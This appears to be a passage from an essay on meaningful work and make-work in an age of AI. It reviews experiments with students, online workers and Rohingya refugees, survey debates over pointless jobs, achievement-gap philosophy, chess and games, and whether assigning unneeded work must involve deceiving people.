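The fastest builders may have minded most when the experimenter took their figures apart. Students who built their first figure quickly tended to build more when the figures piled up, but speed didn't predict how many a student built when the experimenter dismantled them. This is a rough finding, with only 20 students in each group, but it suggests that skilled people get little satisfaction from their skill when its product disappears.

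In a second experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter "s", again for falling pay. They completed an average of 9.0 sheets when the experimenter looked over each finished sheet and filed it under their name, 6.8 when the experimenter put it on a pile without looking, and 6.3 when it went straight into a shredder. The difference between the last two averages could be chance, so ignoring the students' work discouraged them about as much as shredding it.

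Nobody needed these sheets either, yet almost half of the students whose work the experimenter looked at carried on until the pay had dropped to nothing. Seeing the experimenter glance at each sheet and put it in a folder seems to have been enough to keep them going, though the filing may also have suggested that somebody would use the sheets. A toxicologist whose practice reviews go into a database that nobody opens is in much the same position as the students whose sheets went onto the pile. Having someone mark her reviews would help her learn and might also keep her willing to do them.

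These experiments measured how long students would work for small payments in a single session, which is very different from measuring whether people find a career meaningful. The students also knew they were helping with research, so even the shredded sheets served some purpose.

### Telling people what the work is for

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of telling workers the purpose of a task. Through an online marketplace for small tasks, they hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in images. They told some workers that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, gave others no reason, and told a third group that they would discard the results.

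| | Told it helped cancer research | Given no reason | Told the results would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed at least five images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |

Giving people a purpose led them to do more work but did not clearly make them more accurate. Workers who expected their results to be discarded did about as much as those given no reason for the work, but on a strict measure they were about 7 percentage points less accurate. They may not have been discouraged, since there is little point in being careful with something nobody will use. But an official who realizes that nobody acts on his objections will probably check less carefully too, which makes a ceremonial review even more ceremonial.

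People are also good at supplying their own purpose. One worker who had heard nothing about cancer assumed that the "objects" were cells and found this fairly interesting. Among workers who finished, those in the discarded group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than those given no reason for it.

### Pay without work, and work without pay

Bangladeshi law bars Rohingya refugees from formal jobs, and most of those in the country's camps have very little to do. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) ran an eight-week trial with 745 of them. One group got a part-time job walking round their part of the camp four times a day and recording what 15 neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, about three days a week, and paid 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. A second group received the same money just for answering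 a short weekly survey, and a control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

The job raised an index of mental wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar began the trial 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

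After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work. About 70 per cent were willing to do it for no pay. Some 55 per cent still preferred the unpaid week to earning 200 taka for a brief survey.

Hussam and colleagues had told the workers that aid organisations needed accurate data to provide services, but found little sign that this purpose explained the benefit. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men with the job felt more valuable, while men who received only the cash seemed to feel slightly less valuable. The evidence about purpose is indirect, because nobody in the trial did the same job believing the data were useless.

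*The Household at Work* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial with 2,513 married couples in the camps, which added a group that did the job without pay. The table shows the change in wellbeing, in standard deviations, for the spouse who took part.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Cash alone | 0.02 | about 0.04 |
| Unpaid work | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Lane and Kelley (2024) conclude in *The favourable impact of livelihood opportunities for vulnerable Rohingya refugees* that volunteering brought no psychological benefit and that aid programmes should include paid work. Unpaid work cut idle time as much as paid work did, so keeping people busy seems to have done them little good by itself. Paid work may have helped more because a wage is a kind of recognition, since it shows that somebody wants the work enough to pay for it. But the data cannot rule out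 that the benefit of a paid job is just the small benefit of money plus the small benefit of activity.

Unpaid work had surprisingly little effect, given that 70 per cent of the earlier workers would have continued without pay. Those workers made that choice after eight weeks of paid work, whereas in the second trial the researchers decided at random who would work unpaid. People may get more from unpaid work they choose themselves.

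Another experiment, with 432 poor residents of Nairobi, compared people who worked for vouchers with people who had to wait for them. Those who worked felt better. This suggests that paying people merely to be present is a poor way to look after them. It doesn't show that invented work is better than free time, because somebody stuck in a waiting room can't do much with the time.

The refugee trials offer some support for make-work, since the researchers devised the job and it did people good. But the workers believed that somebody wanted the data, and they had few other ways to earn money or feel useful. Hussam and colleagues warn against extending the result to other places and other kinds of work. A statistician who found that her employer was inventing surveys for her to tally might well feel insulted.

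### How many jobs are pointless already?

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book that huge numbers of people, many of them well paid, privately think their own jobs are pointless. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, take his claim to cover 30 to 60 per cent of work. A British survey cited by Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, gives some support for a high figure, as almost 40 per cent of people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world.

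Other surveys have found far fewer workers who think their jobs are useless. Soffia and colleagues found that only about one in twenty European workers rarely or never felt their work was useful, and that the share had been falling. Isarta's *"Bullshit jobs" theory torpedoed by researchers* cites a 2019 study by Dur and van Lent in which 8 per cent of workers saw their jobs as not useful to society. It also reports that this feeling was more common in manual jobs than in the office jobs Graeber singled out.

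The figures differ partly because the survey questions differ. A payroll clerk may be sure that her work is useful, because her colleagues get paid, and still hesitate to say that it contributes to the world. The lower figures better reflect how many people think their jobs have no point at all.

Soffia and colleagues attribute the feeling of uselessness mainly to how employers treat people. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, Burchell said that Graeber was "way off the mark" about how common such jobs are but right to connect people's attitudes to their jobs with their mental health. Burchell thinks employees need respect to value their work, which fits the results of the letter-sheet experiment.

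None of these surveys measured whether the jobs were actually useful. The official who approves pesticide reports for publication at a rate of thirty an hour might sincerely say he helps keep people safe. So even if few workers feel their jobs are pointless, a great deal of work could still be ceremonial.

### When AI does part of the task

AI could make work more meaningful if it took over the dull parts. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is likely by asking 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, from a set of 171 that people can do on a computer. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks more with relationships and dealing with people in person.

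This is a reason to doubt that AI will leave people with the best parts of their jobs. It doesn't show that anyone has lost those parts, because Ranjit and colleagues estimated exposure from patents rather than from the tasks employers had handed over to AI. Someone who enjoys designing posters may also enjoy designing them with AI.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied motivation in four experiments with about 3,500 people, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Some participants did a task, such as writing an email, with an AI system's help and then did a different task alone. The help improved their work on the first task but not the second. People who had just worked with AI found the second task more boring and less interesting.

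The effect may come from contrast, as walking feels slow after cycling, and the experiments do not show that it lasts. It occurs when people go back to working unaided, as toxicologists would have to do in a practice exercise. An agency might get more willing participants if it held the exercise in the morning, before anyone had opened the AI system, though nobody seems to have tested this.

People may also feel that work is less their own. In the small study that measured essay writers' brain activity, those who used an AI model reported the least ownership of their essays. That seems reasonable if the model wrote most of the essay. Feeling less ownership is a problem mainly when the person contributed a good deal and no longer notices it.

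In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely cited paper by a doctoral student there. The paper reported that AI had made scientists at a large materials laboratory much more productive but less satisfied with their work. The claim about satisfaction sounds plausible and still turns up in discussions of AI and work, but the paper is not evidence for it.

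### Achievement gaps

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for what workers might lose when something good happens but nobody deserves much credit for it. It is the opposite of a problem people often raise, that when an automated system does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

In "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap", John Danaher and Sven Nyholm judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much it came from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much the person put into it, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation can weaken the first three. A toxicologist who used to find dangerous flaws in studies, and now looks after the software that finds them, contributes less to the result and uses less of her skill. Longer hours won't make up for this if she spends them on something less valuable.

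On this account, Levent Alpöge's part in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude in November 2026, was still an achievement because his choice of approach helped produce a very valuable result. It was a smaller achievement than finding the whole proof himself would have been. If he had only typed in the question, he would have deserved little praise.

The theory has critics. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard shares the general worry about achievement but thinks talk of "gaps" depends on several ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak version of the thesis, that automation may create such gaps, from a stronger one. The weak version is hard to deny, but it leaves open how often gaps appear and whether something else, such as a share in a team's achievement, fills them.

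People also can't close a gap just by taking the work back. Suppose the toxicologist insists on assessing pesticides herself, although the AI system makes 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applications. She puts in more effort, but the farm workers get a worse result than they could have had. If she knows this and does it anyway for the sake of her own achievement, it is hard to admire her.

### Is work a special source of meaning?

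Losing achievement at work would matter less if people could easily find it elsewhere. The economist Susskind doubts that work has any special connection with meaning. When a survey in 17 rich countries asked people what gave their lives meaning, only a quarter mentioned their job or career. Plato and Aristotle thought manual work made people unfit for citizenship. Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give someone meaning but is not necessary for it.

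On the other side, there is strong evidence that losing a job makes people unhappier than the lost income alone explains. In the 1930s Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the mill had closed and three quarters of families had nobody in work. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and stopped going to cultural events.

Susskind replies that all this evidence comes from societies organised around jobs. Someone without a job in such a society lacks something most of their neighbours have, and may feel ashamed. If hardly anyone had a job, people might find meaning in whatever they did instead. This is a fair point about the distant future, but nobody can test it yet.

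The disagreement affects what governments should do if AI leaves too little work. If people need jobs for meaning, governments have a reason to guarantee everyone a job, even one the market would not provide. If they don't, governments could give people money and let them choose how to spend their time. The refugee trials are evidence for jobs over cash, but they lasted weeks, in a place where people had few good ways to use their freedom.

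In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) accepts that people have plenty of other sources of meaning but still thinks the loss is serious. People build their lives around particular projects over many years. A 55-year-old mathematician who has spent three decades on one family of problems could join a choir and love it, but the choir would not replace what the problems meant to her. Her granddaughter, who has not yet committed to a project, may lose much less.

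### Games, and the example of chess

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people with nothing left to do would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there. She uses a club because she accepts rules that forbid this, and she accepts them because they make golf possible.

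A student who proves a theorem that already has a proof can be playing a game in this sense. Her goal is to have a proof, the rule is not to look it up, and she accepts the rule because she wants to find the proof herself. Suits imagined a world where machines supply everything and computers already hold the answer to every scientific question. A character named Seeker still does research there, the way someone might solve a crossword without looking at the answers.

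This is a problem for the theory of achievement. Danaher and Nyholm hold that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. That makes sense for useful work. A surgeon deserves no credit for operating with one hand tied behind her back. But the difficulty of a game is arbitrary too, and people admire those who play well. A patient wants to get well by whatever method works, whereas a chess player wants to win by playing chess. So whether someone deserves praise for doing a task the hard way depends partly on whether anybody needed the result.

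Chess is the usual evidence that people will keep doing an activity when machines are better at it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team, in the hope that the team would stay ahead of the computer alone. It is no longer clear that the person adds anything. Chess between people has thrived anyway, and in late 2022 the *New York Times* reported that it had not been so popular since the world championship of 1972.

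Not every champion felt the same. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. But most players were never going to be at the top, and someone who has always lost to thousands of people can probably live with losing to a machine too.

Mathematicians who give up hope that anyone will need their proofs are in a different position from amateur chess players, who can still win games against each other. A mathematician of modest ability used to be able to contribute by proving something that better mathematicians had not got round to. AI can get round to all of it, so it can displace modest mathematicians as well as the best ones.

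Chess clubs also forbid computers without harming anyone, but a hospital could not forbid them just to keep diagnosis interesting. Mathematics already has something like chess in its olympiads, where students compete on problems whose answers the organisers know. The olympiads show that solved problems can be absorbing and that people will train for years to solve them, but not that anyone would pay thousands of adults to do it. Crowds will watch a chess champion, but they are unlikely to pay to watch toxicologists read animal studies.

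### What purposes would survive?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the problem further by supposing that technology can do everything and that society has also solved its political problems. He points out that much leisure, which people often assume would then fill their time, also has a practical purpose. Someone who goes to the gym for her health would no longer need to if a pill worked as well, nor would she need to study to know more if a device could put the knowledge straight into her brain.

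Even if machines could do our work better, Bostrom thinks that pleasure, rich experience and activities worth doing for their own sake could survive, along with goals that people set themselves, as in games. Someone might still enjoy the gym, for example. Some purposes might also remain because they involve particular people. If a man has promised to visit his brother, a robot can't keep the promise for him. Similarly, a better jumper from a factory wouldn't satisfy a child who wants one that her grandmother knitted.

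Such wishes can create real demand for human work. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a furniture factory where machines make the tables and people add carvings of their own design. The carving meets a real need if customers want a table that a person has carved, even though a machine could cut the same pattern more neatly. It is make-work if customers don't care and the factory keeps the carvers on out of kindness.

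In research, fewer people care who did the work. A patient wants a drug that works, and hardly anyone minds who discovered it. People may care more about who teaches them or explains a discovery, so a scientist who wants to be needed may have better prospects as a teacher.

### Does make-work have to deceive?

Suppose two mathematicians each spend a month on a theorem that an AI system has already proved. The first knows this and has chosen not to look at the proof. The second doesn't know. Her department head has told her that a company urgently needs the result, but plans to put her proof in a drawer.

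The story about cancer research in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment was false. Workers saw ten doctored, look-alike images in which the researchers already knew where every cell was, and they did not know they were in an experiment. One called it "a privilege to work on something so important". So a false purpose can motivate people as long as they believe it. The experiment did not record how workers would have felt if they had learned the truth.

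In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, through electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they are doing them. If he is right, the second mathematician lacks something she wants, even if she never finds out.

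Her case is milder than Nozick's, since she really does prove the theorem and get better at mathematics. Her only false belief is that somebody needs the proof. People's reactions to the machine are also less clear than Nozick expected. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, many chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may just be a preference for the life one already has.

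The case against deceiving her would hold even without the machine. She might have spent the month with her children or on another problem, and the head of department took that choice away from her. She could also easily discover the lie by asking any good AI system whether the theorem has a proof. If she does, she and her colleagues will have reason to doubt every other compliment from the department.

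People can enjoy make-work without being deceived about it. Nobody is misled about the point of a crossword or a marathon, and the students with the letter sheets worked without pay on a plainly trivial task. But openness alone doesn't make it enjoyable. Guards who make prisoners dig holes and refill them don't hide that the work is pointless, and Ariely and colleagues suggest that such orders are a way of showing who is in charge. The first mathematician's month is worthwhile partly because she chose it and could stop.

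She can't feel that other people need her work if she knows it is only an exercise, and lying to her about it can help only as long as she believes the lie. A department that wants her to be needed has to find work that somebody does need, such as teaching or pointing out where readers get lost in an AI-written explanation.

People can also deceive themselves about whether their work is needed. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines that the people in his ideal world begin to feel that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones machines build, and that scientists need to re-solve problems solved long ago. Eventually they ban the computers, and after a while everyone believes that the work is necessary for survival. A profession that insists on a human signature without ever testing what the signature adds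 could begin to deceive itself in the same way.

Choosing not to know is different from believing something false. A researcher may ask her colleagues not to tell her whether an AI system has solved her problem, just as someone may ask not to hear the score of a match before watching it. She knows the answer may exist and has decided to work as if it didn't.

An AI system might solve a third-year doctoral student's problem one night, and her supervisor might hear first. The supervisor's decision is harder if she hasn't asked not to be told, and it may be tempting to say nothing until she has finished. Waiting a few days, until after an exam, might be kind. Waiting a year would leave her working towards a discovery she can no longer make, when she could have changed problems or looked for a job. If her supervisor tells her, she may still decide to finish the proof in her own way, and she can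 say in the thesis that she did it as an exercise.
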